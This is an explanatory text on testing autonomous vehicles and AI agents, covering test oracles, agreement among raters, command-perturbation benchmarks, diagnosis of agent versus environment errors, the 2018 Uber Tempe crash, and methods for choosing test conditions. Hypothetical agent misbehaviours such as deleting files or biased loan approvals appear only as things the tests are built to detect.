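On a test set of 1,083 clips, the rule-based score had an AUC of 0.58, meaning that a random reasonable clip scored higher than a random unreasonable one 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose clips that the rules had scored low, so the result does not show that the rules are nearly useless in ordinary traffic. In their alternative, a model that reads images and text selects the rules that matter in a scene, and ordinary code applies them. It reached an AUC of 0.79, but they trained it on verdicts from the same annotation project, so labels from another team would be a fairer test.

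### Comparing several systems

In differential testing, testers give the same situation to several systems that do the same job and investigate wherever the systems disagree. The faulty Fourier transform fails this test because its output differs from a second program's. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that researchers have also used the method to look for errors in neural networks that drive cars.

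Two self-driving cars that both drive well may merge at different points before the cones that close a lane, so testers have to compare something coarser, such as whether each car merges at all. A disagreement also doesn't show which car is wrong.

More seriously, the method misses any error that the systems share, because the testers see only agreement. Suppose two systems each choose wrongly in 2 per cent of situations. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04 per cent of situations. If half of one system's errors fall in situations that the other also gets wrong, both are wrong in 1 per cent, which is 25 times as many. Systems may share errors because their developers used the same public training data or bought the same map. Three cars with the old map, for example, could all drive towards the cones. A new version of a program shares even more with the old version,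 so comparing the two is useful mainly for finding out what an update changed.

A recorded human drive can take the place of the second system. Sun and colleagues tested this on 862 pairs of possible paths for which people had confirmed which path was better. People preferred the path closer to the human driver's in 70.5 per cent of pairs, but preferred the path with the better rule-based score in only 56.5 per cent. Comparing a car with a human driver can't reveal the driver's mistakes, and it penalises the car for choosing an equally good path that the driver didn't take.

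### How far human raters agree

*DriveJudge* uses human verdicts as the standard. How reasonable that is depends partly on whether a second group of people would give the same verdicts.

In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) measured how often people agree on whether emergency braking is justified. They ran a simple braking program on drone recordings of real traffic and noted each moment when it would have braked. Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched replays of these moments and rated on a five-point scale whether braking would have been justified. All three gave the same answer in 73 per cent of 204 events.

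Raters would sometimes agree by luck, so Betschinske and Peters also report Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement they observed, and D_e is the disagreement expected if chance alone determined who gave which rating. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The verdicts on braking had an alpha of 0.70, and Betschinske and Peters regard values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable.

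Percentage agreement and alpha can differ widely. When the raters saw a computed verdict for each event and said whether they agreed with it, their answers were identical in 76 per cent of events, but alpha was only 0.12. Almost all the answers were "strongly agree", so chance would have produced nearly as much agreement. An evaluator who reports only the percentage makes the raters look more reliable than the data can show.

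The computed verdict came from a rule that counts braking as justified if the car would otherwise have hit the other road user, assuming it kept to its actual path with constant acceleration. On average, the raters differed from one another by 0.40 points on the five-point scale and from the rule by 0.31. However, one rater, who often gave middling answers, differed more from the rule than from either of the other raters.

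The rule counted 36 events as justified. At least two raters agreed in 34 of these, but all three agreed in only 15. In 18 of the other 21, the driver could have prevented the collision by braking very slightly harder or accelerating a little less. The raters probably agreed about what would have happened in these events but disagreed about whether that made an emergency stop necessary. A clearer definition might settle that disagreement, but more careful viewing would not.

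Raters also overlook plain facts. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped. Betschinske and Peters had told the three raters to flag such overlaps, but individual raters flagged between 50 and 97 per cent of them, and all three missed the same one.

Raters' verdicts depend partly on what they see. Betschinske and Peters suspect that agreement was lower because their replays showed only moving boxes from above. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues had 50 people judge simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. Their safety ratings varied with the complexity of the scene and with whether they could control the car's speed. Two teams that want to compare verdicts should therefore show their raters the same view.

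Because human rating is slow, many researchers now train or prompt a model to do it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviewed 22 early studies of learned oracles for software. Almost all the oracles learned from labelled examples, which limited them to what the labels contained, and many of the studies relied on toy programs. When raters disagree, a model trained on their verdicts will learn some mixture of their opinions.

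Researchers now also use language models as judges without special training, and usually check them against people. In *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026), a language model's scores for answers to what-if questions about traffic correlated at 0.80 with the average scores of three experts, and typically differed from them by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), an automatic judge gave the same verdict on driving decisions as a human annotator for 92 per cent of 200 outputs. Only one person rated each output, so it is unclear how many of the disagreements were the judge's mistakes. If two people would also agree 92 per cent of the time, the judge is about as good as a second person.

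### Three oracles, three rankings

Automatic oracles also disagree with each other. Evans and colleagues scored 474 programs that students had written for an online course on self-driving cars. They used three existing oracles: the course's grading rubric, the scoring rules of a driving competition in the CARLA simulator, and the test rules from Apollo. They averaged the scores over 30 runs and ranked the programs under each oracle. One pair of rankings was strongly correlated, but the other two pairs were only moderately correlated. The programs were the same each time, so the differences came from what each oracle counts and how much weight it gives each item.

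An invented example shows how this affects a single pass rate. Two cars each drive 100 simulated routes. Car A hits a bollard on one route. Car B never hits anything, but on 12 routes it stops for more than 20 seconds without reason.

| Scoring method | Car A | Car B | Better car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes without a collision | 99% | 100% | B |
| Routes without a collision or needless stop | 99% | 88% | A |
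| Minus 5 points per collision, 1 per needless stop | −5 | −12 | A |
| Minus 20 points per collision, 1 per needless stop | −20 | −12 | B |

Each car's pass rate depends on the oracle used to judge it. A reported rate of 99 per cent means little without the oracle's rules, and comparing it with another company's 88 per cent is meaningless unless both companies used the same rules on the same routes.

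*Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021) found 126 metrics in the literature on how well people drive. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for planning software, lists several ways to combine metrics into one score, including a weighted sum and a hierarchy, and leaves the choice to the research community. Reporting collisions, needless stops and other properties separately is safer than combining them. If somebody needs a single ranking, testers can recalculate it with several reasonable sets of weights and state which cars change rank.

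### Changing only the instruction

A driving model can also get a high score while ignoring part of its input. Many driving models receive camera images and a navigation command such as "turn left". If the command always matches the route the human driver took in the recording, a model may score well by predicting the route from the images and ignoring the command.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanContext*, test for this by changing the command and nothing else. The model sees the same scene twice, once with the original command and once with an alternative, and plans four seconds of driving each time. As in metamorphic testing, the testers know how the change should affect the decision. The right effect depends on the circumstances:

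- If the car can take the new route within 2 seconds, it should follow the command.
- If the new route only becomes possible after 4.5 to 8 seconds, it should continue for now.
- If the new route doesn't exist, or the car has already passed the point of commitment, it should reject the command.
- If the command is to move into a neighbouring lane and this is feasible, the car should start to do so.
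- If the car is already partway through a sideways manoeuvre, it should complete it smoothly.

For example, a car that is already turning left should not swing right towards a pedestrian because a new command has arrived.

PlanContext also checks more than a metamorphic relation would. Unless the car is partway through a manoeuvre, each plan must be valid for its own command, and the difference between them must be appropriate. The new plan must also stay within the permitted road area and meet safety criteria, such as those for collisions and traffic lights. A model that makes the same bad plan under both commands therefore fails.

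Li, Gao and colleagues tested 23 public driving models on 9,561 such cases. When the model should have followed a new route at once, the average success rate was 10 per cent and the best was 22. When it should have waited or rejected the command, the average was 57 per cent. A model that ignores commands can do fairly well on the second kind of case, so the overall route score is the geometric mean

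√(success when it should act × success when it should not)

This gives a score of zero to a model that never acts. DynVLA Stage 2, for instance, succeeded in 65 per cent of the cases where it should not act and in none of the cases where it should.

On the same scenes, the ranking by this score had a correlation of −0.54 with the ranking by a conventional measure of driving quality. With the conventional scores from the full test set, which Li, Gao and colleagues also list, the correlation is about −0.02. Both figures support the conclusion that the conventional score doesn't predict how a model responds to a changed command, but together they don't show that good driving makes a model worse at following commands.

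The lane-change results are the most extreme. Of the 23 models, 22 succeeded in fewer than 1 case in 200, and ten never succeeded. If they failed by staying in lane, differential testing among the 22 would have found almost nothing, because they would all have agreed. But an unreasonably strict oracle would also produce such uniform failure. Li, Gao and colleagues had three reviewers independently check 11,500 verdicts without seeing the automatic results, and after discussion the reviewers rejected about 0.7 per cent. This makes a badly broken oracle unlikely. However, the benchmark includes only cases with clear evidence about what the car should do, so the reviewers would probably have disagreed more about ordinary traffic.

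### Scoring a range of acceptable outputs

A language-model agent may respond differently each time it receives the same request, and several of its responses may be acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for such agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Whether a response is acceptable may also depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers.

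Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to next week, at a time when all four participants are free, and to let them know. There are three such times, and countless ways to word the message. A tester who compares the result with one stored answer will reject most good runs. It is better to check each run in parts:

- The final state: the calendar shows the meeting once, at one of the three times, and every participant has received a message.
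- Forbidden actions: the agent did not cancel another meeting or open private messages along the way.
- Quality: a person or an automatic judge finds the message clear and polite.

The tester needs the record of the agent's steps to check for forbidden actions, because the final calendar looks the same whether or not the agent read somebody's private messages. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often read these records when something goes wrong but rarely write automated tests for what they look for.

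A single run is not enough, because the agent may pass once and fail the next time without any change to its software. If it passes *c* of *n* runs, testers can estimate two different probabilities for *k* further attempts:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

P(all pass) = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For an agent that passes 7 of 10 runs, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 99 per cent, while the chance that all three pass is 29 per cent. The first figure is useful to a programmer who asks for three drafts and keeps the best, and the second to a company that lets the agent change customers' calendars without supervision. Both figures are rough, because 7 passes in 10 runs are compatible with a true pass rate between about 35 and 93 per cent.

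Testers should count forbidden actions separately instead of averaging them with other results. An agent that deletes somebody's files in one run out of 20 has a pass rate of 95 per cent, but few people would want to use it. Even after 20 runs without a deletion, the true deletion rate could be as high as about one in seven, by the same calculation used earlier for 300 trips without a horse.

Some faults don't appear in any single run. Huo and colleagues mention banks that might use an agent to approve loans. For a borderline application, approving it and passing it to a human colleague may both be acceptable. But if the agent approves such applications 90 per cent of the time when they come from one district and 40 per cent when they come from another, something is wrong. To find this fault, a tester can submit the same application many times from each district, changing only the address,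 and compare the approval rates.

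## Tracing a wrong decision to its cause

If a driverless car stops for no apparent reason on 12 of 100 routes, its testers know that something is wrong but not what to fix. The cause could be a dirty camera, a coding error, poor training images, or a road on which no car could have done better. Sparrow and colleagues argue that engineers need to find the cause even if they only want to know whether the system is dependable. They can test only a tiny share of the situations the system may face, so their confidence about the rest has to come from knowing why it behaves as it does.

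### Repair it, trade it off or live with it

Sparrow and colleagues ask three questions in order:

1. Did the system perform as expected?
2. If not, is it possible to perform well in that environment?
3. If it is, can engineers simply fix the shortfall, or can they only reduce it by making something else worse?

The example is a radar used to find vehicles on the ground. It uses the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it moves towards or away from the radar.

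A fast vehicle stands out from the background, so if the radar misses it, the implementation has a fault. Engineers should be able to repair that fault without a trade-off.

Slow vehicles are harder to detect reliably, because wind and strong echoes from large objects can cause false alarms even when the radar works perfectly. Engineers can raise the detection threshold, but the radar will then miss more real vehicles. If ten slow vehicles pass every hour, for example, the radar might miss 5 per cent of them and raise 30 false alarms an hour with a low threshold, but miss 20 per cent and raise 4 false alarms with a high one. The high threshold then adds 1.5 misses an hour and prevents 26 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if the people who use the radar judge a miss to be less than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

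A parked vehicle may look exactly like something in the background. Given the sensor and the limits on size, weight and power, there may be no design that finds it, and users then have to accept that the system will miss it.

When a radar misses a vehicle, engineers may need to debug it, make a decision about priorities or add a warning to the manual. They can use physics to work out which response is needed. Sparrow and colleagues point out that most autonomous systems have no comparable theory for predicting which problems are easy and which are hard.

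The paper applies the scheme to two crashes in which Tesla cars using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran into stationary fire engines at more than 50 mph. According to the news reports it cites, the car's radar gives many false alarms for stationary objects while the car is moving. To avoid needless stops, the designers made the system ignore these echoes and relied on the driver to watch for stationary obstacles. If the reports are right, the system probably behaved as intended, and searching for a coding error will not reveal the cause. People cannot reliably stay alert for hours with nothing to do, so the designers would have to reduce both false alarms and missed obstacles, or give the driver a job that people can do reliably.

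### Tasks that no agent could complete

A planner that calculates the correct action can also help show whether any course of action would have succeeded. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses one for this purpose in a tool called AIProbe. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. The robot may plan its route badly, or somebody may have left a pallet across the only route, in which case retraining the robot would not help.

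AIProbe works in three steps:

1. It generates environments and tasks. To spread them widely, it divides the range of each adjustable property, such as the size of a grid or the number of obstacles, into equal bands and draws values from every band. Each task consists of a starting state and a goal.
2. A planner looks for a safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It can take the same actions as the agent but knows nothing about the agent's model or rewards. It tries out sequences in a simulator and backs up when one leads to a forbidden state.
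3. The agent attempts the same tasks. If it fails where the planner succeeded, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner found no safe plan, AIProbe blames the environment.

Mehta and colleagues tested agents in five simulated domains, with 10,000 tasks in each run. They used the published version of each agent and versions that they had deliberately damaged. In one damaged version, they removed information from the agent's description of its state. The table gives averages over ten runs for the four domains in which AIProbe could assign causes.

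| Domain | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Errors by original agent | Errors with information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Three agents sharing out three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird, a video game | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Grid with lava squares | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

The lava grid best shows the method's value. The original agent failed more than two-thirds of its tasks, but every task it failed was impossible. A tester who blamed the agent for each failure would have tried to repair an agent that made no mistakes. When Mehta and colleagues removed the information about lava, the agent also failed about two-thirds of the solvable tasks. It failed exactly as many when they instead removed the penalty for stepping into lava, so a tester can't tell from the count which defect an agent has.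 They intended AIProbe only to separate agent errors from impossible tasks, as a step before finer diagnosis.

In collision avoidance, the damaged agent made fewer errors than the original. Mehta and colleagues found that it flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep it clear of the other aircraft. A low number of failures is therefore weak evidence that an agent's model is sound.

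The method depends heavily on the planner. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so those tasks have no verdict. Some verdicts of "impossible" are also doubtful. In a comparison that allowed 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, while a systematic search, which tries all short sequences before longer ones, found only 20 to be impossible. AIProbe is supposed to confirm such verdicts with a systematic search, but it is hard to see how it could have confirmed most of these. On the lava grid, the two searches gave identical totals.

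In the fifth domain, a two-legged walking robot failed nearly 7,900 of 10,000 tasks, and AIProbe could not assign a cause to any of the failures. AIProbe's planner assumes that the same actions always have the same result, which neither the walker's physics simulator nor a real road guarantees. The reported totals also need care. For the original collision-avoidance agent, Mehta and colleagues give about 54 failures in one table and 483 in another, while the agent errors and impossible tasks above add up to 288.

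Even when the planner correctly finds that a task is solvable, it can be unfair to blame the agent for failing. The planner can try a corridor in the simulator, discover a dead end and start again. An agent that enters the same corridor using only its sensors may have made a sensible choice.

### Perception, reasoning or selection

Once testers know that the system could have done better, they need to find the stage at which it went wrong. Sparrow and colleagues extend the radar example with software that draws a human operator's attention to threats. Suppose the operator keeps missing one type of threat. There are at least five possible explanations:

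- The radar does not detect it.
- Perception puts it in the wrong class.
- Reasoning concludes that it does not merit an alert.
- Selection picks a poor way to alert the operator.
- The operator overlooks a perfectly good alert.

All five causes look the same from outside the system. To identify a perception error, testers have to compare the perception software's output with what it should have produced from the signals it received. If the signals contained no trace of the threat, the sensor is at fault. A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct interpretation. A selection error is a choice that conflicts with the mission's goals even though the system understood the situation correctly and completely.

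An upstream error matters only if it affects what happens later. Mistaking a van for a small lorry makes little difference to a car following it, but it could matter if the software predicts that the two will brake differently. Sparrow and colleagues therefore recommend finding out which errors cause problems downstream before testing a module for them.

When a learned module is at fault, the cause may be a poor algorithm or poor training data. If every "cat" in the training pictures is a house cat or a tiger, the module will probably recognise cougars badly, even if the code and design have no errors. Rare events are especially difficult. Engineers often repeat the few examples they have so that the module sees enough of them. If they then set aside part of the data to check the module, that part contains much the same examples as the training data, so the check reveals little.

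A system can also fail even though every module passes its own tests. The Department of Defense warns that delay, noise or miscalibration in one component can grow into a serious problem in later ones. For example, perception might take 0.2 seconds to report a vehicle's position, as its specification allows, while the prediction software treats that position as current. If the gap is closing at 20 m/s, the prediction starts with a 4-metre error that engineers will not find by testing the modules separately.

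### Incorrect and incomplete world models

Sparrow and colleagues distinguish two ways a world model can lead to a bad decision. The model can be incorrect, meaning that it contradicts ground truth, or incomplete, meaning that it lacks something even the best software would need to make a good decision. An incomplete model may still agree with ground truth in every entry.

A car deciding how to brake can make a wrong decision because its world model is incomplete. On ice, feedback from the wheels about their grip may not be enough, and the car might brake much better if the model also included the temperature, recent weather or the road's surface material. Suppose the car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h and its software assumes that it can brake at 7 m/s². The software will calculate a stopping distance of about 14 metres, but on ice that allows only 1.5 m/s², the car needs 64. It could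 therefore start braking 50 metres too late even if its measurements of its speed and the distance to the junction are exact.

The information may also be present but too coarse. As Sparrow and colleagues note, knowing that it has rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

Testers can find an incorrect entry in the world model by comparing it with ground truth. This comparison won't reveal a missing entry, because the entries the model does contain are all true. To find one, testers may have to supply the missing information and check whether the decision improves. Doing this early is worthwhile because the remedy may be an extra sensor, which is expensive to add to a finished vehicle.

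### Recording the system's internal states

Testers can't compare the world model with anything unless they have a record of it. Cognitive instrumentation means building tools into a system to capture its internal states and the steps by which it reaches decisions. The Department of Defense mentions sensor readings, internal representations of the environment and decision pathways as things to log. For the car approaching the cones, a useful log would contain:

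- the raw sensor data, and the data that the perception software received after filtering
- every change to the world model, such as a new object, a new label or a deleted track
- the predicted path of each road user
- the manoeuvres that the planner considered, their scores and the reason for rejecting each
- the command that the car finally carried out
- the time of every entry, and the versions of the software and the map

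The times matter because the system may reach a correct conclusion too late to use it. Without a record of the rejected manoeuvres, testers can't tell whether the planner never generated "merge left" or generated it and scored it badly.

Comparing such a log with ground truth is difficult because the machine may represent its surroundings in an unfamiliar form. Its world model might be a grid giving the probability that each small square of road is occupied, while the testers' record lists one van and 14 cones. Someone has to decide how to match the grid to the list, and how high a probability counts as detecting a cone.

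Whether a log entry counts as correct also depends on the task. An entry that describes a person pushing a bicycle as two separate objects may be good enough for a car that only has to avoid them, but not for one that has to predict where they will go.

In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues called for new instruments of this kind and noted that military systems often have little space, weight or power to spare for them. Seven years later, the Department of Defense still describes cognitive instrumentation as an emerging solution for which "resources are lacking". It refers testers for guidance to a 2019 paper on explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of learned models understandable. The department expects cognitive instrumentation to add cost and complexity and to produce more data than testers can easily handle. It also warns that the logs may not be enough to explain some AI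 components. If a single neural network turns images into steering commands, engineers can record every number inside it and still not know whether it detected the cones.

### Replaying failures with corrected information

When the logs are good enough, testers can rerun a failure with part of the system's information replaced and see whether the failure disappears. MoDitector used such replacements to check which module had caused a dangerous situation.

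In an invented example, a car fails 40 test runs. The testers first replay each run without changing anything, because failures that come and go by chance would make the later results meaningless. All 40 failures recur. The testers then replace the positions and speeds that the car perceived with the true ones, and 26 failures disappear. Next, they keep the true values and add road surface conditions to the world model, and another 9 disappear. In the remaining 5, the car had correct and apparently sufficient information but still decided badly, so the testers should examine its reasoning and selection.

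The result depends on the order of the changes. The 26 may include failures that road-surface information would also have cured, and some of the 9 may have needed both changes. To find out, the testers run a third set of replays that adds only the road surface. Suppose 10 failures disappear, 4 of them among the original 26. The 40 failures then divide as follows:

| What makes the failure disappear | Failures | What to repair |
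|---|---|---|
| Only true positions and speeds | 22 | Perception |
| Only road-surface information | 6 | The contents of the world model |
| Either change on its own | 4 | Whichever is cheaper |
| Both changes together, but neither alone | 3 | Both |
| Neither change, even together | 5 | Reasoning or selection |

The testers can sort the last five failures into prediction errors and selection errors by replacing the car's predictions with the paths that other road users actually took. If a failure disappears, the prediction was probably wrong. If the car still chooses badly, the fault is more likely in how it selects an action. But those paths were partly reactions to the car. For example, a van that braked because the car swerved would not have braked if the car had stayed in its lane.

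Whenever the car makes a different decision from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer fits, because a car that brakes earlier, for example, should receive different camera images. Testers then need a simulator to work out what happens next. Without one, they can judge only the first decision that changed.

Adding the road surface also changes both the planner's information and the planner itself. If the planner has no input for the surface, somebody has to write code that uses it, for instance by lowering the planner's assumed braking rate. The 6 failures in the second row therefore show that a modified planner with more information does better.

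The 22 failures in the first row may not all be due to faults in perception. If the planner crashes whenever a position is off by 30 centimetres, it may be easier to make the planner more tolerant than to make perception more accurate. The true positions may also include a pedestrian hidden from every sensor behind a parked van. Testers can exclude such cases by supplying only the true positions of objects that were within the sensors' view.

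Testers should replay some successful runs as well as failures, because a faulty decision can happen to do no harm. For example, a car might move into a lane that its world model marks as occupied, and avoid a collision only because the model is wrong and the lane is empty.

The method also suits software agents. If an agent schedules a meeting at a bad time, a tester can replace the calendar data it read with correct data and run the agent again. Because such agents vary from run to run, the tester has to run the agent several times with each version of the data and compare the failure rates.

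### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The vehicle was travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the vehicle's left. The table uses the reconstruction in the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

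| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the lane to the left | None |
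| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 63 km/h.

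The software reported no sensor failures, and it detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away. But its world model was incorrect, because it never labelled her as a pedestrian. The model was also incomplete, because the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she was walking across the road.

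The software also assigned likely goals to road users based on how it labelled them. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away. According to the NTSB, the software could still predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from her observed movement, and only if it kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian. The common summary that the software did not consider jaywalkers is therefore imprecise.

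Uber expected its test vehicles to encounter people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. But the developers did not give the software a corresponding goal for jaywalkers.

The second-to-last row of the table shows a deliberate choice about selection. Uber's developers worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary braking, so they made the software delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If, after the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software slowed the vehicle only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

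This was a trade-off in the sense of Sparrow and colleagues, but a rough calculation suggests that the earlier errors mattered more. When the suppression began, the vehicle was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started emergency braking at once, with the braking building up as fast as the design allowed, it would still have reached that point at about 56 km/h. But 2.6 seconds before the impact, it had about 50 metres left, enough to stop by braking at a comfortable 4 m/s². At that moment, the software labelled the woman as a bicycle for the first time and predicted that she would stay where she was.

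In June 2018, before the investigation ended, Sparrow and colleagues listed four possible explanations, which they stressed were speculation. The vehicle might have mistaken the woman for something harmless, misjudged where she was, wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way, or recognised the danger and left the response to the operator. The logs show wrong labels, wrong predictions and reliance on the operator, so a tester looking for a single faulty stage would have found only part of the problem.

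The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. The contributing factors the board listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo, the vehicle's manufacturer, had installed. The previous autumn, it had cut the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).

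After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second suppression. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result does not show that the suppression was unnecessary at 45 mph.

Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version detected the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, avoiding the collision. Because Uber changed several parts of the software at once, the simulation can't show which change would have saved her. Engineers could find out by replaying the crash with the old software and correcting the label, the lost history and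 the missing goal one at a time.

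## Choosing which conditions to test

When Uber reran the Tempe crash with its new software, it already knew which situation to simulate. Testers usually have to choose situations before they know which ones will go wrong, and there are far too many situations to test all of them.

Suppose the testers of the car at the cones describe each run by ten factors, such as rain, light and the car's speed, and allow four levels of each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Running them all would take two years on one simulator at a minute per run, or 57 years on a test track at 50 runs a day. Varying the timing of events adds more combinations. If a van in the left-hand lane can start braking at any of 20 moments, there are 21 million possible runs, and a second such van raises the number to about 420 million.

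The Department of Defense lists ten factors for the weather alone, then adds terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates, and expects "billions to trillions of combinations". Sparrow and colleagues also count the contents of the machine's memory as a factor, so two runs in identical surroundings may be different tests if the memory differs.

### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once according to a plan, so that every run provides information about every factor. Suppose they want to know how speed, rain, darkness and heavy traffic affect the distance left to the cones when the car finishes merging. With two levels of each factor, there are 16 combinations. If the testers run each of them once, they can estimate the effect of rain by comparing the eight wet runs with the eight dry ones, and they can use the same 16 runs to estimate the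 effects of the other three factors. If they instead changed one factor at a time from a fixed starting point, they would need 40 runs for equally precise estimates and would never test rain and darkness together.

For ten factors at two levels each, a well-chosen set of 32 runs separates each factor's own effect from the joint effects of any two factors, if combinations of three or more have little additional effect. Testers can then drop the factors that don't seem to matter and use their remaining runs on the others. The Department of Defense recommends testing in stages like this, and its regulations require scientific test design of this kind.

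The weakness of designed experiments is that testers have to assume the result changes fairly smoothly between the levels they tried. This is reasonable for braking distance, but much less so for a neural network that fails to detect the cones only when the sun is at one particular angle. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the behaviour of autonomous systems is too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues add in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (2015) that the method works well when a trusted vehicle gets a new engine or sensor, but that in an autonomous vehicle the factors are poorly defined and may be unknown. The Department of Defense, writing later, still considers coverage the most important problem that scientific test design can address. The two positions are compatible, since a method can be the most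 efficient way to use 32 runs without guaranteeing anything about the other million combinations.

### Covering every pair or triple

Testers who worry about isolated faults more than average effects can use a covering array, a list of runs in which every pair of values from any two factors appears at least once. The rationale is that a fault often occurs when only a couple of conditions coincide. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues reported that most failures they examined in ordinary software involved one or two factors, and none involved more than six. This pattern may not hold for a neural network that processes street scenes.

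Ten factors at four levels give 45 pairs of factors with 16 pairs of values each, or 720 pairs of values. Covering them all takes at least 16 runs, because any two factors have 16 combinations, and 28 runs are enough. A standard set of 16 runs covers every pair for five factors. It can be extended to ten by giving each of the other five factors the same level as a partner among the first five. This leaves out only the cases in which two partners have different levels. Another 12 runs, each with the first five factors all at one level and their partners all at another, cover those cases. A similar construction covers all 7,680 triples in 112 runs. Search programs may find slightly smaller sets, but having to replace impossible runs, such as snow at 30 degrees, can add a few.

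Random selection does surprisingly well. If a particular pair of values triggers a fault, 28 random runs have an 84 per cent chance of including it. But they will miss about 118 of the 720 pairs, whereas the array covers all of them.

A coverage percentage is meaningless unless the tester says what it is a percentage of. The 28 runs cover 100 per cent of the pairs, at most 44 per cent of the triples and 0.003 per cent of the full combinations. Software engineers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have executed, but the Department of Defense warns that this doesn't necessarily indicate whether the whole system has been tested adequately. For example, a perception program may execute every line of its code on a sunny afternoon and remain untested in other conditions.

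All these percentages also measure coverage only of the environmental model. The testers with the old map could run all 112 tests and cover every triple of values without ever placing a cone in the road, because no factor in their model describes a closed lane. Tests can also miss conditions that fall between a factor's levels. If the four levels of rain are 0, 2, 5 and 10 millimetres an hour, the tests will miss a fault that appears only at 7, even with 100 per cent coverage.

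### Searching for failures

A covering array is fixed before testing starts, whereas a search program uses the results so far to choose the next run. Sparrow and colleagues call efficient search one key to dealing with the explosion of possible states, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

Adaptive stress testing is one such method. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that warns pilots of collisions. The search program controls whatever the system under test cannot, such as the van's movements and the errors in the radar. At each time step it picks a disturbance, and the simulator works out what happens next. At the end of the run, the program gets a score, which in simplified form is

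Σ ln p(x_t) − (a fixed penalty + the distance by which a collision was avoided)

Here p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance chosen at time t, and the program subtracts the part in brackets only if there was no collision. The distance guides the search towards near misses until it finds a crash. A learning algorithm repeats this many times and favours choices that led to high scores.

The sum of logarithms makes the program favor likely failures over unlikely ones. Suppose the car crashes if the van accelerates violently, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or if the radar makes three moderate errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The three errors together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the van's acceleration gets the higher score. The ranking depends on the accuracy of these probabilities, which someone has to supply. A search that finds no failures doesn't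 prove that the system is safe, because it may have missed some.

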